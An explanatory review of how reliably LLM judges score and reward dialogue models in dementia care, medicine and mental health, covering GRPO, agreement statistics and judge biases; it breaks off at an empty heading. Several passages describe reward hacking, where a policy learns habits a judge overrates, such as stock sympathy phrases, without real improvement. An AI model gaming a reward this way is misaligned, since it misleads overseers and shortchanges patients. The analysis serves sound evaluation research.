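# Reliability of LLM judges as reward models in specialised dialogue

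## What does it mean to use a language model as a judge and as a reward?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or labels all or part of a conversation. Developers use LLM judges to measure how well dialogue systems perform and to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many replies, each reply gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Using LLMs as judges became common in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could stand in for human raters of chatbots. In the same year, Liu and colleagues introduced G-Eval, a method for grading generated text with GPT-4.

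### From a conversation to a score

In an invented case from dementia care, a caregiver brings a woman her evening tablets. "My husband does those," she says, looking past him. Her husband died some years ago. The caregiver answers that her husband took good care of her, and asks if she would like the tablets now or after her tea. "Two sugars," she says. After a silence, she adds, "He never... the blue cup." The caregiver says, "I'll come back after tea," and she smooths her sleeve. It is hard to tell whether she has agreed to anything.

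In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a dialogue model for conversations of this kind and print their judge's instructions. These give the judge the role of clinical evaluator, the whole transcript and six criteria with fixed points. The caregiver earns 2 points for addressing the patient's mistaken belief within the first three turns, 3 for making progress towards the care task or postponing it to a named time with the patient's tacit acceptance, 1 for not repeating the same correction more than twice, and 2 for a safe ending. The caregiver loses 2 points for long digressions and 2 for distress that arises at the end. The judge returns a short structured record that marks each criterion as met or not met and lists the turns that serve as evidence. The points add up to a score from 0 to 8.

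The conversation about tea earns 8 points if the judge counts "two sugars" as tacit acceptance, and 5 if it does not.

### Forms of judging

A written list of criteria like this one is a rubric. Zheng and colleagues described two simpler forms of judging. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one overall score to one answer. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either form can include a reference answer to grade against, though nobody can supply one for a conversation with a frightened patient. In grading maths questions, the judge's failures fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20 when its prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately.

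Pairwise comparison is better at detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ten conversations make 45 pairs, while single-answer grading needs only ten verdicts. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, single-answer grading agreed with people about as often as pairwise comparison did on clear-cut cases, and less often when ties counted. A rubric splits the overall judgement into smaller questions that a person can check one at a time. Somebody still has to choose the criteria and their weights, and the judge has to answer each question correctly.

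A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that receives its criteria as text, with no change to its weights. Developers can also train dedicated judges. *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM and PandaLM among these, and Prometheus among models that grade against an explicit rubric. A trained reward model, in the narrow sense, typically learns from comparisons between answers to the same question and outputs only a number. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, contrasts reward models with pairwise judges because reward models score each response independently. People can read at least some of a prompted judge's standards in its prompt, but they cannot read a reward model's standards, which are stored in its weights.

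"Reward model" also has a wider sense that is more useful here. It means anything that turns a model's behaviour into the number that training increases. In this sense, an LLM judge is one kind of reward model, and a program that checks a booking database is another.

### From the score to the policy

The policy is the dialogue model under training, and a trajectory is one complete conversation that it produces with a user, real or simulated. A common way to feed scores into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The policy produces N trajectories from the same starting point, the reward model scores each of them, and every score *r* becomes an advantage *A*:

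$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

Training makes the words in a trajectory more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how much one update can change the policy, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of the model.

Song and colleagues sample ten trajectories per scenario, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. A is the conversation about tea. In B and C, the caregiver keeps the woman calm but drops the subject of the tablets, and each conversation scores 5 points. In D, he addresses her mistaken belief but gets nothing else right, and scores 2. The last two columns show what happens if the judge misses the tacit acceptance in A.

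| Trajectory | Score | Advantage | Score after the misreading | Advantage after the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1.41 | 5 | +0.58 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | +0.58 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | +0.58 |
| D | 2 | −1.41 | 2 | −1.73 |

With the correct scores, training reinforces A, discourages D and does neither to B and C. The misreading is one wrong answer on one criterion, but it changes all four advantages, and training now reinforces dropping the tablets as much as arranging to give them later.

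A judge that scores every conversation one point too high does no harm under this formula, because the mean also rises by one point and the advantages stay the same. If the judge gives all four conversations the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. GRPO depends on the order and spacing of scores among conversations that begin alike and may differ little, and judges are least reliable when the differences are small. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100 per cent of the time when one chatbot was far better than the other, but about 70 per cent of the time when the two were close. Several attempts by one policy at the same scenario will often be even closer in quality than those chatbots were.

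The scores described so far are trajectory rewards, each covering a whole conversation. Basic GRPO applies that score to every turn, so a poor reply gets the same credit as a good one in the same conversation. A turn reward scores a single reply. *DeepSeekMath* tried something equivalent in mathematics by scoring each reasoning step. The advantage at each step was the sum of the normalised scores from that step to the end, so a step also got credit for what came after it. To provide turn rewards in dialogue, a judge must assess every reply, often with very little text to go on. Song and colleagues avoid these verdicts by computing turn rewards from changes in a simulated patient's distress and resistance.

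### Measuring a finished model and training a new one

Song and colleagues use a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family as the judge during training and a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to evaluate the finished policy. The policy is also a Qwen model, and they wanted to keep a shared family style from inflating the final scores.

When a judge evaluates a finished model, it may make many mistakes, but the model cannot adapt to them. During training, the model adapts to every score, and a single training run in this study involved roughly 40,000 calls to the judge. If the judge slightly overrates a habit, such as using a stock phrase of sympathy, training makes that habit more common. The reward then rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

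During training, the policy's conversations also drift away from those used to check the judge. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old trained reward model may no longer be good enough for the current policy, and describes repeatedly retraining it on the policy's latest output, mixed with 10 per cent of older data. A prompted judge stays the same unless somebody rewrites the prompt or replaces the model. A high agreement rate on transcripts from before training is therefore decent evidence that the judge is reliable for measurement, but much weaker evidence that it is reliable as a reward.

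### Consistency and validity

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict under equivalent conditions, and valid if the verdict is right. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) first test consistency by adding typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to the judge's instructions, and only then compare the judge with people. None of the seven models they tried was acceptably consistent on every criterion.

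Asking one judge the same question repeatedly is an easy check, but consistent answers do not show that the judge is right. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairwise comparisons. It picked the right answer in 46.3 per cent of them, slightly worse than chance. Taking the majority of five votes raised this only to 48.2 per cent, because the judge kept making the same mistakes. Across the Qwen3 judges, the correlation between errors in repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97.

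Inconsistency, however, limits validity. In the same study, a stronger judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Each comparison has one right answer, so whenever the verdict changed, one of the two must be wrong. Averaged over both orders, the judge is therefore wrong at least 7 per cent of the time, and we can calculate this minimum without consulting an expert.

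### Measures of agreement and error

Suppose that an expert and an LLM judge each label 100 conversations as successes or failures.

| | Expert: success | Expert: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Judge: fail | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 82 per cent (76 plus 6), which sounds respectable until one notices that a judge that passed everything would reach 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

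$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance if two raters labelled conversations independently, using each label as often as the expert and the judge do. The expert calls 80 per cent of conversations successes and the judge passes 90 per cent, so in 100 conversations they would agree by chance on 72 successes and 2 failures, which makes *p_e* 0.74. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

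The same raw agreement can indicate a much more reliable judge when chance agreement is lower. Song and colleagues report that their measuring judge matched the majority of human raters on 81.3 per cent of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.64. The raters chose from three labels, and the two figures together imply a chance agreement of only about 48 per cent. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and weighted kappa penalises small disagreements on an ordered scale less than large ones.

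Two rates show which way a judge errs, which kappa does not. The true acceptance rate is the share of successful conversations that the judge passes, and the false acceptance rate is the share of failed ones that it passes. The judge in the table passes 76 of 80 successes (95 per cent) and 14 of 20 failures (70 per cent), so it misses most failures. The Youden index is the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, here 0.25; a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one 0. If the two rates hold steady, the index does not depend on how many conversations succeed. With 50 successes and 50 failures, the same judge's raw agreement would drop to 62.5 per cent, but its Youden index would stay at 0.25.

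A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, suits graded scores. It replaces each score with its rank and measures how well the two rankings match, from −1 to 1. For the table above, where almost all the scores are tied, it is 0.33. A judge that scores every conversation one point above the expert has a rank correlation of 1 with the expert, although the two never give the same score. The one-point difference would be harmless in GRPO but a serious fault in a judge that applies a pass mark.

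### What makes a dialogue specialised

All of these measures treat somebody's label as the truth. For general chatbots this is only a moderate problem. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers to 80 questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. On the first answer in each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with these people 85 per cent of the time, and they agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. Those figures leave out ties, which removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, the rates were 66 and 63 per cent.

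Later work applied this result to fields where nobody had tested it. *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (2025) cites it to support using GPT-4 to score AI therapists on empathy, logical coherence and guidance, though the researchers also hired two psychotherapists as evaluators.

Graduate students can tell a clear answer from a muddled one, but it takes training to know whether a caregiver should have corrected a woman with dementia who believed her dead husband was alive. Some dementia care methods gently correct such beliefs, and others go along with them to reduce acute distress. Song and colleagues give their policy ten methods to choose from and say that none is a universal gold standard.

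Experts also disagree with one another. In the same study, six caregivers and four domain experts compared pairs of replies, with three raters per pair, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. It fell to 0.43 for comparisons between the trained policy and GPT-5.4. These two were closely matched, and some raters cared more about natural speech while others cared more about calming the patient. The judge's kappa of 0.64 is higher, but it measures agreement with the majority vote of three raters, which is steadier than any one rater's choices, so comparing it with the experts' kappa is unfair to the experts.

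The outcome may also lie outside the transcript, which ends too early to show whether the woman takes her tablets after tea. A reader also has to infer how distressed she was from her words and gestures. The same gap is plainer in customer service, where an agent may say that it has changed a booking, but only the booking system can confirm it.

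## How closely do LLM judges match experts in medicine and mental health?

To check a medical judge, researchers usually ask clinicians to label some of the same material and count how often the judge agrees with them. The result means little without knowing how often the clinicians agree with one another. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports both. The benchmark simulates conversations in which hospital staff explain medicines, follow-up visits and warning signs to a patient who is going home, and DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, judges how well they went. A nurse and a physician each compared two outputs for 49 simulated cases. They agreed with each other 85.7 per cent of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.715), and the judge agreed with them 79.6 per cent of the time (kappa 0.591).

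So the judge is a slightly worse second opinion than another clinician would be, though it is hard to say how much worse from 49 cases. If each case counts once, the two percentages correspond to 42 and 39 cases, a difference of three, and the judge's true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 66 to 89 per cent. The clinicians also had an easier task than the judge normally does, because they chose between two outputs instead of rating each conversation by itself.

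Results from Rwanda are less encouraging. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges and six clinicians rate answers to questions from community health workers. Models had written some of the answers and other clinicians the rest, and each was scored from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. The judges were Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-OSS and MedGemma, all from 2025, and newer models may do better. The average kappa was 0.32 between two clinicians but only 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. Agreement was higher between two judges (0.53), and higher still when a judge rated the same answers again (0.90). The judges therefore shared a fairly consistent standard, but it differed from the clinicians'.

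The judges scored single answers rather than conversations. Williams and colleagues left Rwandan clinical guidelines and worked examples out of the prompts to see what each model could do unaided. They think a fuller prompt might narrow the gap.

Other researchers have found judges that match clinicians better than a second group of clinicians does. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) had a jury of several LLMs score 300 diagnoses that expert panels had already scored. Other human panels rescored 30 of the cases, and their scores were further from the original panels' scores than the jury's were. The human comparison rests on only those 30 cases, and a written diagnosis is easier to assess than a consultation. Still, the result suggests that the human benchmark, meaning how closely experts agree with each other, can be quite low.

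### How expert disagreement limits the result

When experts disagree, even a perfect judge cannot agree with all of them. Suppose that conversations are either good or bad, that the two are equally common, and that each expert labels a conversation correctly with probability *a*. If the experts make their mistakes independently, the kappa between two of them is

$$\kappa_{\text{experts}} = (2a - 1)^2$$

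and a judge that is right with probability *j* has this kappa with any one expert:

$$\kappa_{\text{judge}} = (2j - 1)(2a - 1)$$

For a perfect judge, *j* is 1 and the kappa is 2*a* − 1, which is the square root of the experts' own kappa. On these assumptions, the clinicians in *DischargeSim* are each right about 92 per cent of the time, and a perfect judge would get a kappa of 0.85 against them. The reported 0.591 implies a judge that is right about 85 per cent of the time. In the Rwandan study, a perfect judge would get roughly 0.57. The formula fits five-point ratings only loosely, but 0.22 is so far below 0.57 that disagreement among the clinicians cannot fully explain the gap.

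The weak point is the assumption that clinicians make mistakes independently. Those who trained in the same hospital may make the same mistakes, which would increase their agreement but not their accuracy.

Some measures of agreement also favour judges that avoid extreme scores. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health assistants that talk to patients, a jury of LLMs and a group of licensed clinicians scored six aspects of each assistant's performance. The jury came within one point of the clinicians 79 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the aspect. On the quality of triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), it came within one point 84 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for pairs of clinicians. *PatientAgentBench* attributes this to the jury applying the written criteria more consistently than individual clinicians do. That may well be right, but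 agreement within one point is weak evidence unless we also know how widely the scores were spread. On a five-point scale, for example, a judge could give every conversation a 4 without reading it and still be within one point of any clinician who gave a 3, a 4 or a 5. Two clinicians with firm and opposite views would agree much less often.

A judge's agreement score depends as much on which experts it is compared with as on the measure used. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) includes a study in which one judge agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority only 51 per cent of the time. On a yes-or-no question, any answer agrees with at least one expert when the experts are split. Agreement with at least one expert therefore rises as the experts disagree more, whereas a reliability score should fall.

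A similar problem arises when one expert is stricter than another. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges assessed whether 50 answers were suitably uncertain when important information was missing. All four passed more answers than the stricter of two independent clinicians did. This alone is weak evidence that the judges are too lenient, because the other clinician would also look lenient beside the stricter one. However, the judges' mistakes leaned more heavily towards leniency than random disagreement would. GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once, and even Grok, the most balanced of the four, was too lenient 10 times and too strict 4 times.

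### Which criteria judges get right

The evidence suggests that LLM judges do well when someone else has already supplied the medical knowledge, and badly when they have to supply it themselves. This differs slightly from the distinction one might expect, between things anyone can see in a transcript, such as whether the doctor referred the patient to a specialist, and softer qualities.

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) simulates consultations that end with the model doctor naming a diagnosis, which GPT-4o then judges as correct or incorrect. Three resident physicians labelled 300 of the dialogues. The researchers adjusted the judge's prompt on 100 of them and tested the final prompt on the other 200 to avoid overstating agreement. The judge matched the physicians' majority verdict 88 to 90 per cent of the time, with a kappa of about 0.70 to 0.80.

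That is one of the better results in medical dialogue, partly because the prompt includes the true diagnosis. The judge has to compare diagnoses, treating "kidney stone" as equivalent to "nephrolithiasis" and "appendicitis or gastroenteritis" as not committing to either, but it does not have to diagnose the patient. It still disagreed with the physicians on about 20 to 24 of the 200 dialogues.

*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) gives its judge similar help. Simulated patients hold an unsafe belief, such as that they can safely ignore an alarming symptom, and press the model over five turns to agree. The judge, Qwen3-32B, labels each reply as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. Its prompt includes the unsafe belief and the safe position, which a physician checked for all 600 cases. The cases cover only topics on which public health advice is unambiguous.

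Two human annotators, not described as clinicians, labelled 100 of these conversations, or 500 replies. Mean agreement among the two annotators and the judge was 92.5 per cent, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.837. These figures combine the judge's agreement with the annotators and the annotators' agreement with each other. If 92.5 per cent is an average over the three possible pairs, the judge's average agreement with the annotators was 88.75 per cent if the annotators always agreed with each other, and higher if they did not.

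The two figures together imply a chance agreement of about 54 per cent, as expected with two labels. With all three labels, in the proportions the judge used for this model's replies, chance agreement would be about 37 per cent. The comparison may therefore have left out the ambiguous replies or merged them with another label. The judge called a fifth of this model's replies ambiguous, and those are presumably the hard ones to judge.

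The same distinction may explain why two larger studies conflict. OpenAI's HealthBench is a set of health conversations for which clinicians wrote separate yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply gives a particular dose. Its developers reported that GPT-4.1 graded as well as a human expert on all 34 criteria they evaluated. In the Rwandan study, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of eleven criteria. Williams and colleagues point out that their criteria were general, such as agreement with medical consensus, and that raters applied them to every case on a five-point scale. A judge using such general criteria has to work out that a reply needed a dose, which a HealthBench criterion would already specify. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the two studies also differ in their judges, patients and languages.

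Williams and colleagues count a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score is almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. This tests whether the judge is too harsh or too lenient on average, so a judge could pass while ranking the individual answers badly. Gemini was too lenient on eight of the eleven criteria and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight, but either might still rank the answers well.

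Some of the failures went beyond leniency. No judge detected any demographic bias in roughly 3,000 responses, and virtually all the judges gave every response full marks on that criterion, although the local clinicians found bias in some. The judges were also better at noticing when an answer left out something important than when it included something irrelevant.

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Consilium* that a judge needs checking on each criterion separately. They had six physicians rate written second opinions on 110 difficult cases, using eight criteria that include factual accuracy, management and safety. They then tuned the instructions for GPT-OSS-120B one criterion at a time, using 80 cases, and kept 30 for validation. A step like this seems necessary for this family of models, since GPT-OSS without tuning matched the clinicians on none of the eleven criteria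 in the Rwandan study.

### Completeness, and agreement for the wrong reasons

The hard part of judging whether an answer is complete is deciding which missing advice matters. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three judges (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM, a medically trained model) and three kinds of rubric. The simplest was a three-point scale for missing content, and the others were a five-point scale of potential harm and a checklist specific to each question. The judges assessed single answers to patients' questions from two collections. One was MedExpert, in which clinicians had marked what each of 540 answers left out and how dangerous the omission was. The other was a subset of 1,281 HealthBench conversations.

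DeLucia and colleagues evaluate the judges by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. Medical training did not help, and OpenBioLLM never exceeded 0.59.

The best judge was GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale. From its published error rates, we can work out that on HealthBench it passed about 63 per cent of the complete answers and 32 per cent of the incomplete ones, which gives a Youden index (see the previous section) of about 0.3. On MedExpert it passed about 11 per cent of the complete answers and 7 per cent of the incomplete ones, for an index of about 0.04. It caught 93 per cent of the incomplete MedExpert answers, but it did so by calling nearly every answer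 incomplete.

A hospital could not use these judges even to decide which answers a clinician should read first. To catch 90 per cent of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read 90 to 92 per cent of all answers, about as many as if they picked answers at random.

Adding worked examples to the prompt mostly made the judges stricter. With examples, Llama on the simplest rubric caught 47 per cent of the incomplete HealthBench answers, up from 4 per cent, but its AUC rose only from 0.53 to 0.63. GPT-5 Mini caught 57 per cent, up from 39 per cent, but its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. A developer who looked only at the number of problems caught would have considered both changes successful.

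Judges given the clinicians' checklists for HealthBench reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues rightly set this result aside. The HealthBench data had no ready-made verdict on each answer, so they had GPT-4.1 grade the answers against the same checklists and treated its grades as the truth. The high AUCs therefore mostly reflect agreement between LLMs doing the same exercise. Reliance on GPT-4.1's grades also weakens the other HealthBench results a little. The MedExpert labels are better evidence because they came straight from clinicians, and the judges did worse against them.

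Even when the clinician and the judge in the study agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons often differed. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician marked the answer as incomplete because it didn't warn her about weights falling on her abdomen, while the judge did so because it didn't list symptoms and conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that should make her stop. Among all the answers that both called incomplete, the judge identified the clinician's main concern in only 24.6 per cent. The reasons partly overlapped in 45.2 per cent and had nothing in common in 30.2 per cent. GPT-5 Mini sorted the reasons after the researchers had labelled a few examples, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

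When the LLM judge wrongly called an answer incomplete, it was usually because the answer left out something the clinician considered optional. In the answers it wrongly passed, the judge had most often failed to identify the clinician's concern at all.

A judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may be tolerable for evaluating a model, but it is much worse as a source of reward. A policy trained on this judge would learn to add the paragraph about pre-eclampsia and would still not tell the woman about the falling weights.

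The table sets these results side by side. The measures differ, so the rows show a pattern and not a ranking.

| What the judge decides | What its prompt supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diagnosis correct? (Mohamed and colleagues) | The true diagnosis | Kappa of 0.70–0.80 with the majority of three physicians |
| Does the reply endorse an unsafe belief? (Joy and Farhan) | The belief and the safe position | 92.5% mean agreement among the judge and two people |
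| How safe is the assistant clinically? (*PatientAgentBench*) | A general rubric | Within one point of clinicians 79% of the time, the lowest of six aspects |
| Is the answer complete? (DeLucia and colleagues) | A general scale or a checklist | AUC of 0.49–0.66, where 0.5 is guessing |
| Does the answer show demographic bias? (Williams and colleagues) | A general criterion | Full marks for nearly every response, against the view of some clinicians |

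*PatientAgentBench* also found that the jury was more generous than the clinicians on only one of the six aspects, whether the assistant completed its task, which it scored 0.22 points higher on average. Task completion sounds like the most factual of the six, so this result counts against the idea that visible acts are easy to score.

### Mental health

In mental health, the evidence is weaker and the results are generally worse. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), which concerns chatbots that talk to people with psychosis, describes an earlier mental health test in which Park and colleagues found very little agreement between general-purpose LLM judges and human raters. The suggested reasons are a ten-point scale and criteria that were too broad and not tailored to any condition.

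Both reasons are plausible. On a ten-point scale, no clear line separates a 6 from a 7, so even two good raters will often differ. Broad criteria also hide the fact that the right reply depends on the illness. If a man believes that his neighbours are poisoning him, a chatbot that agrees may sound warm and attentive, and a judge scoring "empathy" might well reward it, though the reply could do him real harm. But for the woman with dementia in the previous section, going along with a false belief is an accepted method of care. A judge using a criterion that does not mention the condition has no basis for scoring these two replies differently. The psychosis researchers therefore wrote criteria specific to psychosis, though they left some open to interpretation.

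In earlier work, GPT-4 scored AI therapists on empathy, coherence and guidance, which are broad in the same way as Park and colleagues' criteria. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a human therapist would have approved.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* similarly reports that GPT-4o agreed with experts less closely on mental and behavioural health than on the quality of medical images, where it reached a kappa of 0.88. In the completeness study, clinicians in young adult mental health and prenatal care wrote the MedExpert questions, and the judges performed close to chance on them. The published figures combine the two specialties, so we cannot tell how much of that failure came from the mental health questions.

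The dementia judge of Song and colleagues did better, with a kappa of 0.64, but it compared pairs of replies, so it did not have to decide what each score on a scale means. Their raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.52, which by the formula above limits a judge's agreement with any single rater to about 0.72.

### Scores bunched near the maximum

A correlation can make a judge look bad because the conversations are too similar. Suppose that an expert and a judge have the same average score and the same variance, σ². If *D* is the average squared difference between their scores, the correlation between them is

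$$r = 1 - \frac{D}{2\sigma^2}$$

The same errors therefore lower the correlation more when the variance is small. If 100 conversations are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 5 and the judge is one point off on 16 of them, the variance is 2, *D* is 0.16, and the correlation is 0.96. Now suppose all 100 conversations are good, and the expert gives 90 of them a 5 and the other ten a 4. The judge also gives 90 5s and ten 4s, but only two of its 4s go to the same conversations as the expert's. It is again one point off on 16 conversations, but the variance is now 0.09 and the correlation drops to 0.11. Exact agreement is 84 per cent in both cases.

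| | Scores spread from 1 to 5 | Scores nearly all 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation | 0.96 | 0.11 |

Judges' scores can bunch near the top of the scale. When Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 score how thoroughly each model covered six discharge topics, on a scale that evidently ends at 5, GPT-5 Mini averaged 4.96 overall and 4.99 on three of the topics. Scores this high leave almost no room to distinguish its better conversations from its worse ones. The simulated patients also took a multiple-choice exam on what they had heard, where scores were well below the maximum. They got 85 per cent right after talking to GPT-5 Mini and 84 per cent after talking to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, although Llama's coverage score was clearly lower at 4.64.

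Not every low correlation can be excused in this way. In the second example, the judge misses eight of the ten weaker conversations and marks down eight good ones instead, so the low correlation accurately reflects how useful the judge is on this material, though it is unfair as a description of the judge in general.

The narrow range matters for training because a policy that has already improved produces mostly good conversations. GRPO also magnifies small score differences, since it divides by the group's standard deviation. If nine conversations out of ten score 5 and one scores 4, the one that scored 4 gets an advantage of −3 and the others get +0.33. In the earlier example, eight out of ten such low scores would be mistakes, and the policy would learn to avoid conversations that the expert thought excellent.

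### Long answers and a judge's own answers

Judges and clinicians disagree partly because some judges favour longer answers more strongly. Williams and colleagues found that an answer one standard deviation longer had 1.20 times the odds of a higher rating from six practising clinicians. The odds ratio was the same for GPT-5, slightly lower for MedGemma, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. Claude's average scores were still the closest to the clinicians', which shows that a judge can match experts on average while giving length too much weight. Longer answers can be better, but length seems unlikely to deserve so much more weight than the clinicians gave it.

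Judges may also favour answers from their own model, but this bias is difficult to measure because those answers may actually be better. The same problem arises with the clinicians in Rwanda, who had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher rating to answers from fellow clinicians, a stronger preference for their own group than any LLM judge showed. They may have been biased, or they may have recognised local knowledge that the models lacked.

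Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid this difficulty by holding the answer fixed. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions that American physicians had asked in practice. The same eight models then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. For every answer, the researchers took the average rank from the seven other judges and subtracted the rank from the judge that had written it:

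$$D = \text{average rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from its own judge}$$

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, *D* is 2. All the judges rank the same text, so the answer's quality cancels out. *D* averaged 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers, including those whose answers the others ranked among the weakest. The preference appeared with and without a rubric. Revealing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09 places, so the judges were not relying on the names. Most likely, each model writes and judges answers by the same criteria.

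The effect was smaller in dialogue. The same models played the doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. They ranked their own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the other judges did, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer. The consultations used different cases from the written questions, so the smaller effect may be due to the cases rather than the format.

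Ansari and colleagues compare judges with other judges, not with clinicians. Their result shows that a judge rates itself more favourably than the other judges do, but not whose ratings are more medically accurate. The seven other judges include a second model from the same company as the judge. If that model shares the preference, the figures understate how much a company's judges favour its models.

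A judge's preference for a familiar style affects training less obviously than it affects a league table. Under GRPO, the conversation in a group that sounds most like the judge will get the largest style bonus. An equal bonus for every conversation would cancel out, but conversations in a group differ in style as well as in quality.

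## Can a judge recognise what a speaker means but does not say?

People often mean more than their words state, and listeners work out the rest. The philosopher Paul Grice called this extra meaning implicature. In his account, listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which normally means following four maxims: give enough information but not too much (Quantity), say what is true (Quality), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative. If a man answers an invitation with "I have to be up at five", his friend assumes the answer is relevant and takes it as a refusal.

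Another philosopher, John Searle, described indirect speech acts, in which a speaker uses the form of one act to perform another. "Can you reach the salt?" is a request phrased as a question. When the woman with dementia in the first section said "My husband does those" about her tablets, she made a statement that worked as a refusal.

In an invented case from therapy, a widower told his therapist some months ago that he kept going only because his dog needed him. Now the therapist asks how his week has been, and he says, "My sister's taking the dog. One less thing to worry about." He may be hinting that he is thinking of suicide, and the right reply is to ask him directly. A judge that understands the hint would score that question above warm congratulations on solving a practical problem, but a judge that takes him literally would prefer the congratulations and mark the question down as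 abrupt.

### Where a judge can go wrong

A judge may miss what the man means. It may also recognise the meaning, and state it correctly if asked, but still score the wording because its rubric rewards warmth and the congratulations are warm. Or it may be unable to tell what he means, because he mentioned the dog months ago and the judge receives only today's transcript. A stronger model would help with the first problem and a better rubric with the second, but with either change the judge would still lack the earlier conversation.

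One reason Song and colleagues give for avoiding LLM judges at the level of single turns is that judges "can misread fragmented or indirect patient responses". The next section covers fragmented speech. The claim about indirect speech is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from tests of whether a model can pick the intended meaning of a remark from a list. That is a narrower task than a judge's, which is to score someone else's reply to the remark.

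A simple model shows how far apart these can be. Let *u* be the probability that the judge understands a hint, *s* the probability that it scores the reply correctly once it has understood, and *g* the probability that it scores the reply correctly without understanding:

$$\text{accuracy} = us + (1 - u)g$$

Suppose a judge passes or fails each reply, and is right half the time when it misses a hint. If it understands 95 per cent of hints but scores only 65 per cent of those cases correctly, it is right 64 per cent of the time overall. A judge that understands only 45 per cent of hints but scores 90 per cent of those cases correctly does better, at 68 per cent. Tests of understanding measure only the share of hints a judge understands, not how accurately it then scores the replies.

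Misunderstanding lowers accuracy more in the widower's case, because the literal reading reverses the score and *g* is close to zero. If *g* were zero, the same two judges would be right 62 and 41 per cent of the time. Understanding therefore matters most when the literal and intended meanings call for opposite scores, which is also when mistakes do the most harm.

### Understanding indirect speech

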